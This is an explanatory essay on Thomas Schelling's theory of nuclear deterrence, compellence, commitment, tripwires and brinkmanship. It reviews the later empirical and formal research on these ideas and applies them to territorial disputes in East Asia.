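# Schelling's theory of nuclear deterrence and crisis bargaining, and how it applies to East Asia

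## What problem was Schelling trying to solve?

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist and one of the most influential writers on nuclear weapons. He studied how governments use armed force, and above all threats, to bargain with each other. He did most of this work between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were acquiring the means to destroy each other. War between them looked too ruinous to fight on purpose, yet both kept building weapons and making promises they could keep only by going to war. Schelling wanted to know what a government could still achieve with such weapons, and at what risk. Scholars and officials now ask the same question about East Asia, where the United States and its allies face China and North Korea.

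Little in Schelling's early career pointed to military strategy. A naval officer's son from California, he took a degree in economics at Berkeley in 1944. He then worked for the US budget bureau, studied at Harvard and left to help run the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, as he recalled in *Autobiography* (2005). He also spent three years in the White House and the president's executive office, working largely on foreign aid, according to a biographical note from Darwin College, Cambridge. He was a professor at Yale when his articles on bargaining attracted interest at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, describes him as still a newcomer to nuclear strategy in 1958. He spent the next three decades at Harvard and ended his career at the University of Maryland.

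Schelling shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, and the citation credits his "game-theory analysis". Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each side's best move depends on what the other side does. Schelling thought the label odd. According to Wilson, he said that the publications the committee stressed most came before he knew any game theory, and he denied that the theory had shaped work on security at all. He did borrow its way of posing problems, but his books contain far fewer equations than stories about drivers, children and kidnappers.

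*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats most conflicts as bargaining, because each side's success depends partly on what the other chooses to do. In a wage dispute, for example, the union and the employer want different things, but both lose if the firm goes bankrupt, and the most successful strike may be one that never takes place. Schelling recalled that even John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, confessed that he had always thought of conflict and common interest as separate and had not seen that one dispute could involve both. The approach assumes that governments calculate their advantage consistently, and Schelling warned that the result might be a good approximation of real behaviour or "a caricature".

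*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin, proposed that the superpowers avoid a war neither wanted by accepting that each could destroy the other and agreeing to limit their weapons. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling returned to threats and examined how a state could use the fear of war to its advantage. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), finds these projects at odds because one tries to reduce the danger of nuclear war and the other to exploit it. He has a point, although a government may reasonably want to keep the danger small and also want the other side to remember that it exists. Much of the difficulty in Schelling's theory comes from trying to do both.

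### Brute force and the power to hurt

In the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or holds something without needing the opponent's consent. Coercion changes what the opponent chooses to do, by threatening or inflicting harm. A tank can push through a crossroads whatever the other drivers want. An ordinary motorist who tries to go first is threatening a collision that would damage both cars, and the threat works only if there is a driver in the other car who sees him, values that car and has it under control.

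The same act of war can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. At Verdun, in the First World War, the German army set out to kill French soldiers in enormous numbers. Schelling wrote that this was brute force if the purpose was to remove the infantry that stood in the army's way. It was coercion if the purpose was to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would give up, because that left the decision with the French.

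Two countries can both hurt each other, even though their armies cannot both overpower each other, because one side's ability to inflict pain does not cancel the other's. A country with no hope of winning may therefore still have something to bargain with. Harm is most useful in bargaining while it is still only a threat, just as a kidnapper loses his leverage if he kills the hostage.

Coercion therefore needs a victim who can see that giving in is the better deal. A line of algebra makes the conditions plain, though the notation is not Schelling's. Let *c* be what it costs the target to comply and *h* the harm it faces. Let *p* be the chance, as the target sees it, of suffering that harm if it refuses, and *q* the chance of suffering it even after complying. The target does better to comply when

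*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *h*

Both *p* and *q* depend on credibility, the degree to which an opponent believes a threat or promise will be carried out. If the target doesn't believe a threat, *p* is zero and the size of the harm makes no difference. A threat also fails when *q* is as high as *p*, because a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in.

Schelling argued that nuclear weapons changed how quickly a state could devastate its enemy and whether it had to win the war first. In earlier wars between equals, an army had to beat the opposing army before it could do its worst to the people behind it. Nuclear weapons let either side, even the losing one, devastate the other in hours without winning a single battle. Schelling did not think the change was in the number of people a state could kill. He observed that by August 1945 the United States could probably have exterminated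 the defenceless population of Japan without nuclear weapons, given enough time and persistence. He also cautioned that if one side could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, the advantage would go to whoever fired first. His argument therefore holds in full only when each side has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

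### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

A coercive threat can aim to stop an opponent from starting something, which is deterrence, or to make an opponent act or stop what it is already doing. There was no handy word for the second aim, so in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling offered "compellence" as the best he could do.

Schelling used cars to explain the difference between deterrence and compellence. If I park across your path, I have made my threat and can sit still, and you decide whether to collide. If you want me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash. To deter, a side sets up a threat and waits, indefinitely if necessary. Compellence requires the threatening side to act first, and often to keep applying pressure until the other gives way.

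This creates several difficulties, the most obvious of which is timing. A deterrent threat needs no deadline because it takes effect whenever the opponent crosses the line. A compellent threat does need one, since otherwise the opponent can keep delaying without consequence. The deadline must allow enough time to comply, but not so much that the opponent feels no pressure to act.

Telling an opponent to "go back" also raises the question of how far, while "stay where you are" is clear. Schelling's example was a hypothetical Western move to relieve Budapest in 1956, when Soviet troops were crushing the Hungarian revolt. If the Soviets had given way in the city, the West might then have demanded that they give way in all of Hungary, and perhaps beyond it. An opponent that cannot tell where the demands will end has little reason to meet the first one.

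Yielding to compellence is also visible. A government that refrains from attacking can say, perhaps truthfully, that it never meant to attack, but one that withdraws its troops under threat has backed down in front of its own public, its rivals and its allies. The pressure itself can therefore make complying harder. Schelling noted that a coercer can reduce the humiliation by keeping its demands vague or private, but then the opponent may not know what would satisfy the coercer.

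Governments also consist of many people, so persuading some of a country's leaders may achieve nothing if the ones who hold power have staked everything on refusing. In Schelling's account, Japan surrendered in 1945 as much because authority shifted within its government as because anyone changed their mind.

All coercion includes a promise to show restraint if the opponent complies, which Schelling called assurance. The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if it also implies "and if you stop, I won't". In the inequality above, assurance keeps *q* low. In deterrence, the opponent sees the promise kept every day that it stays back and nobody shoots. Compellence is harder because the opponent has to trust the promise before seeing it kept. For example, a state told to retreat a mile has to believe that it won't then be told to retreat another.

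The historical record fits the view that compellence is hard, but it does not quite prove that compellence is harder than deterrence. Biddle, in *Coercion Theory* (2020), cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. No equally solid rate exists for deterrence, because when an attack does not come, the threat may have prevented it or nobody may have planned one. Schelling's reasons for the difference are more persuasive than the percentage.

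Biddle also distinguishes between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial, as later writers often do. Punishment means threatening an opponent with harm that outweighs what it would gain, and denial means convincing it that its attack would fail. A threat of denial is easier to believe, since a country that can defeat an invasion hardly needs to prove that it would want to.

### Why a promise to an ally is hard to believe

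The central problem is that once both sides can retaliate, carrying out a threat of all-out war would destroy the side that made it as well as its opponent. The threatened harm, *h*, is enormous, but the opponent may doubt that anyone would carry out a threat that destroys both sides, so *p* shrinks towards zero.

People expect a country to defend its own territory, even when defence is futile. Schelling remarked that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had stayed up all night checking whether it was the right policy. Going to war over the German attack on Poland was different, because Britain might have chosen not to. Similarly, nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Deterring an attack on an ally is called extended deterrence, and Schelling devoted most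 of his ingenuity to it.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records President Charles de Gaulle telling John F. Kennedy, in Paris, that the American promise to defend Europe dated from a time when only the United States had nuclear weapons in any number. Now that each superpower could destroy the other, de Gaulle said, Washington would find it extremely difficult to decide to use nuclear weapons. He expected it to do so only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. Kennedy replied that the defence of Europe and the defence of the United States were the same thing, and that American troops stood in Europe so that any attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on the United States. "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," de Gaulle answered. He then asked when the weapons would be used, though he thought that in Kennedy's place he would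 not know either.

De Gaulle had his own reasons for pressing the point, since he was building a French nuclear force and wanted France to regain control of its own defence. Kennedy asked him why, once France had the bomb, the Germans should trust a French promise any more than the French trusted an American one. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. That is a fair reply as far as it goes, but it implies that no country's guarantee is beyond doubt.

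Americans came to ask whether a president would trade Pittsburgh for Paris. Gavin explains in an interview with the Texas National Security Review that Washington could not simply drop its promise to protect its allies, because the promise was meant partly to keep them from building their own nuclear weapons. To make the promise believable, Washington kept the option of using nuclear weapons first and built forces that could strike the enemy's. Reassuring allies in this way could make the rivalry more dangerous, because it gave the Soviet Union more reason to fear a surprise attack.

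Schelling thought such promises could still work, because the harm from a nuclear war is so great that even a small chance of it may restrain a careful government. A state might maintain that chance by binding itself to its threat, or by letting both sides share a risk that neither fully controls.

### The four disputes in East Asia

Schelling noticed that once a territorial dispute becomes fluid, the strategies for taking, holding and recovering the territory look much alike. This matters a great deal in East Asia, where the parties often disagree about who is holding territory and who is taking it, so one government regards as deterrence what its neighbour regards as compellence.

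In the South China Sea, China claims the islands and reefs inside a dashed line that takes in most of the sea. Taiwan makes much the same claim. Vietnam claims the whole of the two main island groups, the Paracels in the north and the Spratlys in the south. The Philippines claims many of the Spratlys and also Scarborough Shoal, a reef off its main island. Malaysia claims some of the southern Spratlys, and Brunei claims waters there. China holds all of the Paracels, and every claimant except Brunei has outposts in the Spratlys. Of the Southeast Asian claimants, only the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States. The United States takes no side on who owns the land but says the treaty covers attacks on Philippine forces, ships and aircraft in these waters.

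Taiwan governs itself under the name Republic of China. The People's Republic of China, which has never ruled the island, claims it as its own territory and does not rule out taking it by force. The United States has no defence treaty or formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. American law provides for selling the island defensive weapons, and Washington has traditionally left open whether it would fight to defend it.

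Japan administers the Senkaku islands, a small uninhabited group in the East China Sea. China, which calls them the Diaoyu, and Taiwan both claim them. The American treaty with Japan covers all territory under Japanese administration. The US government has said that this includes the islands, but it takes no position on who owns them.

North and South Korea face each other across an armistice line, with no peace treaty. Each long claimed to be the rightful government of the whole country, though North Korea has more recently renounced unification and called the South a separate, hostile state. They also dispute their western sea boundary. South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, which stations troops there. North Korea has defence treaties with China and Russia.

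The United States, China, Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei do not. Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary.

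## How can a threat be believed if carrying it out would be ruinous?

A government that threatens a ruinous war has to persuade its opponent that it would still carry out the threat when the time came. Schelling's answer was commitment, which means taking a step that makes backing out of a threat or promise impossible or damaging to the state. A simple game shows why such a step can help.

An attacker decides whether to seize a piece of territory. If it attacks, the defender decides whether to yield or fight. The numbers give the value of each outcome to each side.

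| Outcome | Attacker | Defender without a commitment | Defender with a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender yields | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Attack, and the defender fights | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Without a commitment, the defender loses 1 by yielding and 5 by fighting, so it will yield if attacked. The attacker can work this out in advance. Since it gains 1 by attacking and nothing otherwise, it attacks, no matter how firmly the defender has promised to fight.

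Now suppose the defender has already taken a step that adds 6 to its loss from yielding. It would lose 7 by yielding and still lose 5 by fighting, so it would fight. The attacker expects to lose 5 if it attacks, so it does not attack. The defender therefore avoids the added loss and ends with 0 instead of −1, even though it made one of its options worse and improved none of them.

A commitment can deter an attacker who doubts that the defender would fight. If the attacker puts the chance of a fight at *r*, an attack is worth (1 − *r*) × 1 − *r* × 5, or 1 − 6*r*, which is a loss whenever *r* is more than one in six. But the commitment deters only if the attacker knows about it. If it doesn't, it attacks, the defender fights and both lose 5. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets build a doomsday machine that responds automatically to a nuclear explosion on their soil, without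 telling the Americans.

A state can use commitment to take things as well as to protect them. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, applies the same payoffs to a crisis in which either side may escalate and neither knows what the other will do. In the outcome he considers most reasonable, each side escalates a fifth of the time, disaster follows in 4 percent of cases, and each side's expected payoff is −0.2. A side that visibly commits to escalating before the other moves can expect 1, but if both commit, each loses 5.

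### Ways of giving up the choice

The oldest way to make such a threat believable is to cut off one's own retreat. An enemy may keep advancing in the hope that an army will retreat across the bridge behind it, but if the army has burned the bridge, Schelling wrote, the enemy has to consider what soldiers will do when they can only resist. Hernán Cortés beached his ships in Mexico for this reason, and the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where evacuation under fire would have been extremely difficult. Slantchev points out that the Trojans in the *Iliad* got the principle backwards when they kept trying to burn the Greeks' ships, which would have left the Greeks with no way home.

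A side can also leave its opponent with the last chance to avoid a clash. Schelling took this idea from accident law, which blames the driver who could still have stopped when the other no longer could. Demonstrators who lie down in front of a bulldozer use the same tactic, because once they cannot get up in time, only the driver can prevent bloodshed. Governments usually do this by getting into position early. After American troops landed in Lebanon during a crisis there in 1958, any significant Soviet intervention nearby risked a direct fight with them, and Moscow had to decide whether to take that risk.

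Another method is to take the decision out of the government's hands. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American statesman Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word. Switzerland had used the method more systematically in 1940, telling every soldier in writing that the country would fight if attacked and that any order to the contrary was enemy propaganda.

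A country can make its threat more believable by delegating the decision to someone less likely to hesitate. Some strategists proposed giving nuclear weapons to West German troops, who would presumably be less reluctant than Americans to use them early in a war in Germany. Schelling was unenthusiastic about relying on displays of temper, and thought a country spending 50 billion dollars a year on defence should get something less idiosyncratic for its money. Slantchev objects to automatic systems because a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a harmless event.

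More commonly, governments stake their reputation. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on defending Taiwan, then usually called Formosa, to accompany a new agreement with its government. Schelling saw the resolution as a public ritual, aimed mainly at China and the Soviet Union, that made backing down intolerably embarrassing for the United States. (Washington's later ambiguity about Taiwan preserves the option of backing down, which this ritual was meant to remove.) A government cannot do this for every small place in the world without making its pledges less credible. It also cannot cancel a pledge with a few words, since a pledge that was easy to cancel would have impressed nobody.

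Finally, a government can station a tripwire force, one too small to win, where an attack on it should bring the whole country into the war. American troops in Europe had this role, as Kennedy told de Gaulle. When an earlier administration asked Congress for authority to keep army divisions there in peacetime, it argued openly that the divisions were not meant to defend against a superior Soviet army.

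### The garrison in Berlin

The Western garrison in Berlin combined most of these methods. After the Second World War, the western part of the city was under Western control but lay inside communist East Germany. It was held by about 12,000 Western troops, 7,000 of them American, who were surrounded by the Red Army. Schelling asked what such a force could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought they would die in a way that made it impossible for the fighting to stop there. They had nowhere to retreat to, and because they were already in place, the Soviets would have had to cross the line. The American government's prestige was also tied to them. Washington might have preferred losing half a city to fighting a war, but it might well have preferred war to losing it along with 7,000 soldiers and the value of its word.

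The garrison also made an attack hard to disguise. Slantchev notes that the Soviets would have needed a large force to overcome the American troops, and nobody could have mistaken an invasion of that size for a border incident.

Schelling thought the commitment to West Berlin was credible because its limits were so clear. The Western powers also had claims concerning the whole city, but they had never made clear what they would do to uphold them in East Berlin. When the communist side built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the West could interpret its obligations strictly or leniently, and it chose the lenient interpretation. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected this. If the West had committed itself to knocking the wall down, the communist side might not have built it.

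The West's response to an attack on its own sector was much less certain. The West would presumably try to hold the city, then to drive the attackers out, then perhaps to retake what it had lost. At some point the war would no longer be about Berlin. In Schelling's view, the West was really threatening to start a process that might quickly get out of control.

### Getting round a commitment

An opponent who is afraid to challenge a commitment outright can use salami tactics, gaining ground in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Governments do much the same when they stop a convoy or fly over a border. They call it an accident if the other side objects; otherwise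 they do it again and soon claim it as a right.

To see why this works in the game, suppose the attacker cuts the territory into ten slices and takes them one at a time. Losing a slice lowers the defender's payoff by 0.1, while fighting still lowers it by 5. The extra penalty for yielding may not apply, because few people will accuse a government of betrayal for not starting a war over one slice. Yielding can therefore be the defender's better choice each time, even though yielding ten times gives up the whole territory.

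A clear threshold helps the defender because even a small step across it is an unmistakable breach, but it also shows the attacker how much it can do without crossing it. The American treaty with the Philippines has this problem at sea, where someone has to decide when harassing a ship becomes attacking it. A vague threshold may keep a cautious opponent away, but it may also tempt a bold one to find out where the line is. Schelling suggested that a country without reliable tripwires could set an occasional booby trap by sometimes reacting when it did not need to. That might discourage small trespasses, but neither side would know which trespass might start a war.

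### Does backing down ruin a reputation?

Schelling believed that a country's commitments depend on one another. He argued that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe that it would react in another. If Washington let them take California, for example, they would have reason to expect that it would not fight for Texas. He also cited an example from ancient Spain, where Rome failed to defend its ally Saguntum against Hannibal and soon afterward sought an alliance with another people, the Volciani. They refused, and one of their elders told the Romans to look for allies where no one had heard what happened to Saguntum.

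The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubted that governments judge an adversary's resolve by whether it has backed down before. Mercer drew on psychology to argue that leaders usually attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances, so they don't conclude that it is irresolute by nature and will retreat next time. Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers based their predictions of what opponents would do on how often those opponents had backed down. Power and the interests at stake explained their judgements better.

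Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied that researchers who study crises look for evidence of reputation too late. By the time a crisis begins, a government has already used its opponent's past to judge how much that opponent cares, so it has little reason to mention that past again. In 1982, for example, Argentina's foreign minister thought Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands because it had preferred to make deals over colonial disputes since the Suez crisis of 1956. Argentine leaders discussed this before they invaded, so a historian who read only what they said afterward would miss it.

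Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which countries others choose to challenge, using data on 2,332 militarised disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to open fighting. They lowered a country's reputation score if it had yielded without using force, and reduced the penalty gradually over ten years. A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in the past decade. This comparison accounts for national power, distance, alliances and how often the country got into disputes. A change of leader did not noticeably reduce the risk of a challenge.

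Their results support a narrower claim than Schelling's. When they counted only challenges from countries other than the one that had won the concession, the increase in risk fell to about 60 percent. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, but yielding over other issues had no clear effect on territorial challenges. This suggests that a government that gives up one island should worry more about its other islands than about its allies on another continent.

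Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo added in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, that countries that keep their alliance promises attract more partners and get better terms. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected, in the magazine's *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), that they had measured how disputes ended, not what anyone thought of the countries involved. Perhaps countries that are good at winning disputes have fewer of them. The objection is fair, though their study answers part of it by accounting for national power. Opinion has still moved towards their view, and *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, a later journal article, describes growing agreement among scholars that reputations exist and that leaders as well as states have them.

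Pfundstein Chamberlain's work suggests that a reputation for carrying out threats may not be enough. By her count, the United States followed through on its compellent threats in every crisis between 1945 and 2007, yet most of those it made after the Cold War failed. Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 and still refused to give in. She argues that weak states believe the United States will start a war but doubt that it will make the sacrifices needed to finish one.

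She blames this partly on the use of force now requiring less sacrifice, since a threat that takes little sacrifice to make reveals little about how determined a government is. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, doubts this, partly because her success rates, 55 percent during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards, come from only 19 cases. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes, and without them the earlier rate drops to 27 percent. He thinks adversaries understood the United States perfectly well. For example, Barack Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya before its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, fell in 2011, so Gaddafi did not have to guess how far Washington would go.

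### Do tripwires work?

*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) challenges the idea that soldiers' deaths will drag their country into a war. In 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, German submarine attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. American peacekeepers were killed in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, and the United States eventually withdrew from both places.

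An attacker that expects intervention may still go ahead if it thinks it can finish before help arrives. It would be relying on a fait accompli, taking a limited gain without consent and expecting that the other side will not fight to reverse it. Reiter and Poast conclude that troops deter when there are enough of them to change the local balance of power.

They cite the origins of the Korean War as evidence. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Joseph Stalin to back an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans put the number at between 500 and 2,400. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion, on the understanding that it would be over before the Americans could mount a strong resistance.

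Reiter and Poast don't claim that the troop withdrawal was enough to cause the war. The Soviet Union had also tested its first atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. The few hundred Americans who stayed behind were also a poor equivalent of the Berlin garrison, because Washington had made no comparable public commitment to South Korea. Schelling thought nobody could have confidently predicted in May 1950 what the United States would do. The episode is good evidence that Stalin cared about speed and numbers, but a weak test of a tripwire backed by a firm pledge.

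Belgium in 1914 is a better example, although no British troops were stationed there. German generals expected Britain to fight if they invaded Belgium, but they planned to invade anyway because they thought British troops would arrive too late. A small British garrison would only have confirmed their expectation that Britain would fight, whereas a larger one might have delayed their advance. Nuclear weapons make it harder to assume, as the generals did, that a fight will do little harm, since a quick victory on the ground does not protect the winner from retaliation.

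Evidence from Soviet archives has also weakened the Berlin example. Reiter and Poast report that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later intended to invade West Berlin, so the garrison may have had no attack to deter. But Schelling wrote that if a threat is in place before anyone thinks of attacking, there need never be a decision not to attack. He could be right, but this kind of deterrence would leave very little evidence for historians to find.

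Researchers have used surveys to test whether the public would demand war. Reiter and Poast describe an experiment in which Michael Tomz told participants about a president who threatened to drive out an invader and then did nothing. People disapproved more when they read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar reaction in Britain with a story about a prime minister who failed to act on a threat against terrorists who had captured British soldiers. Disapproval was higher when the story said that four British pilots had died. These experiments measured disapproval of leaders who didn't carry out their threats, not support for a war.

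Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave asked about intervention itself, as they report on the political science website Good Authority (2018). They showed each of 1,200 people recruited online five pairs of imaginary conflicts, randomly varying 15 details. Having American troops in the victim's country raised support for intervention by only about three percentage points, whether there were a few thousand or tens of thousands. An alliance treaty added about five points. Support was about 15 points lower when the intervention would probably fail than when success was almost certain, and about 17 points lower when people expected more than 10,000 American casualties instead of several hundred.

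The troops in that experiment had not come under attack. Musgrave and Ward (2021), in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, ran two more experiments in which troops were attacked. Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the answers fitted a desire for revenge better than concern about America's reputation. People may react differently to real deaths than to imaginary ones, and a president who wanted a war could stir up their anger.

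Some research is more favorable to tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism makes it hard for a government to abandon even a small force. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) uses data since the Second World War and finds that American forces on an ally's territory strengthen deterrence, while forces stationed nearby do not. This result fits Schelling's view that presence shows commitment, but it also fits Reiter and Poast's view that troops deter because they can fight. It is likewise hard to tell whether any deterrent effect of the American troops in South Korea comes from the commitment they show or from their ability to fight.

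The surveys make it hard to accept Schelling's claim that the deaths of a garrison would guarantee a wider war. But a tripwire may deter an attack without making war certain. In the game, if the attacker would lose a hundred times what it hoped to gain, even a 1 percent chance of war should be enough to stop it.

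## How does brinkmanship work?

Even a 1 percent chance of war can deter an attacker, but a government cannot create that chance just by announcing it. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a government that says it may retaliate also admits that it may not. Its opponent will guess that it won't retaliate if it is free to choose, because retaliating would be ruinous. If the opponent then goes ahead and the government does not retaliate, the opponent will think it guessed right.

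Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government starts something smaller that it cannot fully control and that might lead to a ruinous war, instead of threatening to start that war deliberately. The opponent only has to believe that war might come through a false alarm, a misunderstood order or an officer's panic, even if nobody would choose it. Schelling called this brinkmanship, a word already used in American politics. It means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, so that the other side gives way first.

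Schelling compared brinkmanship to rocking a boat. A man who threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows is hard to believe. He is more convincing if he starts rocking the boat, but the rocking has to create a real risk of capsizing. Similarly, Schelling wrote, a government can't simply announce that it was about 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control.

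Schelling imagined the ideal tool for brinkmanship as a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day with a known chance of starting a total war, and the box's owner shows the Russians that nothing can stop it until they comply. Real governments have cruder methods, such as sending an armoured column up a blocked road or joining a limited war. A limited war hurts the opponent directly and also raises the chance of a much bigger war. Because that risk puts pressure on the opponent, a side may have reason to fight a limited war even if it expects to lose.

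Schelling applied the same idea to tripwires. A single wire either sets off a war or fails. He replaced it with a series of wires, each with some chance of setting off a war, so the danger grows as the enemy crosses one after another.

Threatening a small risk of war can be safer than threatening certain war, because the opponent may be unable to comply. It may have gone too far to stop, or it may be unable to restrain an ally. A government that has threatened certain war must then fight or lose its credibility, but if it has threatened only a one-in-twenty chance of war, it will probably avoid war. Compellence is another reason to keep the risk small, because the danger begins at once and lasts until the opponent complies. If the risk is too high, war may break out before the opponent has time to give in.

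A state that gets through one crisis without war has little evidence that brinkmanship is safe. Schelling observed that someone who survives a single turn of Russian roulette has no reason to conclude that the game is safe.

### The climbers on the slope

Schelling's best-known image of brinkmanship is two climbers roped together near a chasm. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since he would die too. If the edge were sharp and the ground firm, one climber could walk right up to it without frightening the other, because he could always stop.

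Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, with loose stones underfoot and gusts of wind. Two climbers are roped together on the slope. If one moves further down, he may slip despite his best efforts and drag the other with him, and neither can tell exactly how great the danger is. The climber who is more frightened, or who cares less about the quarrel, has a reason to give way before either falls.

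Brinkmanship differs from the game of chicken, although people often confuse the two. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the standard version, each driver chooses whether to swerve, and if neither does, they are certain to crash. A driver therefore has to convince the other that he would drive into a collision. A climber on the slope only chooses whether to take another step, so he never has to choose to fall. He can watch what the other climber does before taking the next step, and he can turn back, although that means losing the contest.

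### How much risk is worth running?

A government in such a contest has to compare the risk of disaster with the cost of giving in. Let *W* be the value it puts on winning, *C* the value of conceding and *D* the value of disaster. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if it stands firm, and suppose for now that the other side will give way if disaster does not come first. Standing firm is then worth (1 − *r*) × *W* + *r* × *D*. This is at least as good as conceding as long as *r* is no higher than

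*r*\* = (*W* − *C*) / (*W* − *D*)

The formula follows from Schelling's argument, though the notation is not his. The numerator is how much worse conceding is for the government than winning, and the denominator is how much worse disaster is than winning.

Suppose two governments both value winning at 0 and disaster at −1,000, but the value of conceding, *C*, is −20 for the first and −50 for the second. Rather than concede, the first can tolerate a risk of disaster of up to 20/1,000, or 2 percent, and the second a risk of up to 50/1,000, or 5 percent. Both fear war equally, but the second can tolerate more risk because it would lose more by backing down.

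Now suppose they raise the risk in five steps, each carrying a 1 percent chance of disaster. The chance of getting through all five safely is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95.1 percent, so the total risk is about 4.9 percent. It is slightly less than 5 percent because a later step adds risk only if the earlier ones have passed safely.

| Steps | Total risk of disaster | Within a 2% limit? | Within a 5% limit? |
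|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.99% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2.97% | No | Yes |
| 4 | 3.94% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 4.90% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 5.85% | No | No |

If both governments could see this table, the first would concede at once because it would know that the second could outlast it, and neither would need to run any risk. A contest makes sense only if at least one government is unsure of the other's limit.

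Suppose that the first government is considering one more step, and will concede if the other side doesn't give way afterwards. The step carries a 1 percent risk of a war in which the government would lose 1,000, so its expected loss is 10. The step is worth taking only if the other side has at least about an even chance of giving way. The second government would lose more by conceding, so for it the same step is worth taking if the first has only about a one in five chance of giving way.

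Both governments can therefore continue because each thinks the other is about to stop. If each had a limit of 5 percent but believed the other's was 2 percent, each would expect to win by the third step. After five steps, neither would have won, and they would have run a nearly 5 percent chance of war.

Governments might keep taking risks in a crisis, because a risk they have already survived no longer counts against taking the next one. A government that keeps believing the other side is about to give way may take one reasonable-looking step after another until it has run a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

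A larger demand also raises the limit on the risk the target will accept, because the target would lose more by conceding. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, argues that powerful states tend to ask for more and may therefore fail more often. They ask for less when they know the target is determined, which makes the target more likely to agree.

One of his examples is Stalin's attempt in 1939 to make Finland give up territory to help defend Leningrad. Soviet negotiators kept pointing at a map and asking the Finns whether they would give up a particular island. The Finns saw that the Soviets were testing how much they would concede, and refused to cooperate. Stalin did not think they would dare to resist and reduced his demands only slightly. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, though Finland eventually lost more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

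### What Powell's models add

The American political scientist Robert Powell modelled brinkmanship as a series of formal games. In his 1988 model, a crisis is a sequence of bargaining moves in which each state is uncertain of the other's resolve, meaning how much risk it would accept to avoid conceding. Because of this uncertainty, the more resolved state can lose. In the example above, the government with the 5 percent limit will concede if it thinks the other has less than a one-in-five chance of giving way at the next step, so it may lose to an opponent with a limit of only 2 percent. Every government therefore has a reason to exaggerate its resolve, since appearing determined can help it as much as actual determination.

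In the standard accounts of brinkmanship, the side willing to run the greater risk won, and battlefield strength hardly mattered. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added a choice about how much force to use. A challenger that sends a larger force is more likely to take what it wants, but it also creates a greater danger of nuclear war. The defender can try to stop the challenger by raising that danger further.

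Powell found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. This may help explain salami tactics, since a challenger that fears the defender's resolve has a reason to send a few boats instead of a fleet. His model also addresses the stability-instability paradox, the idea that the more confident two nuclear powers are that a small fight will stay small, the safer it is for either to start one.

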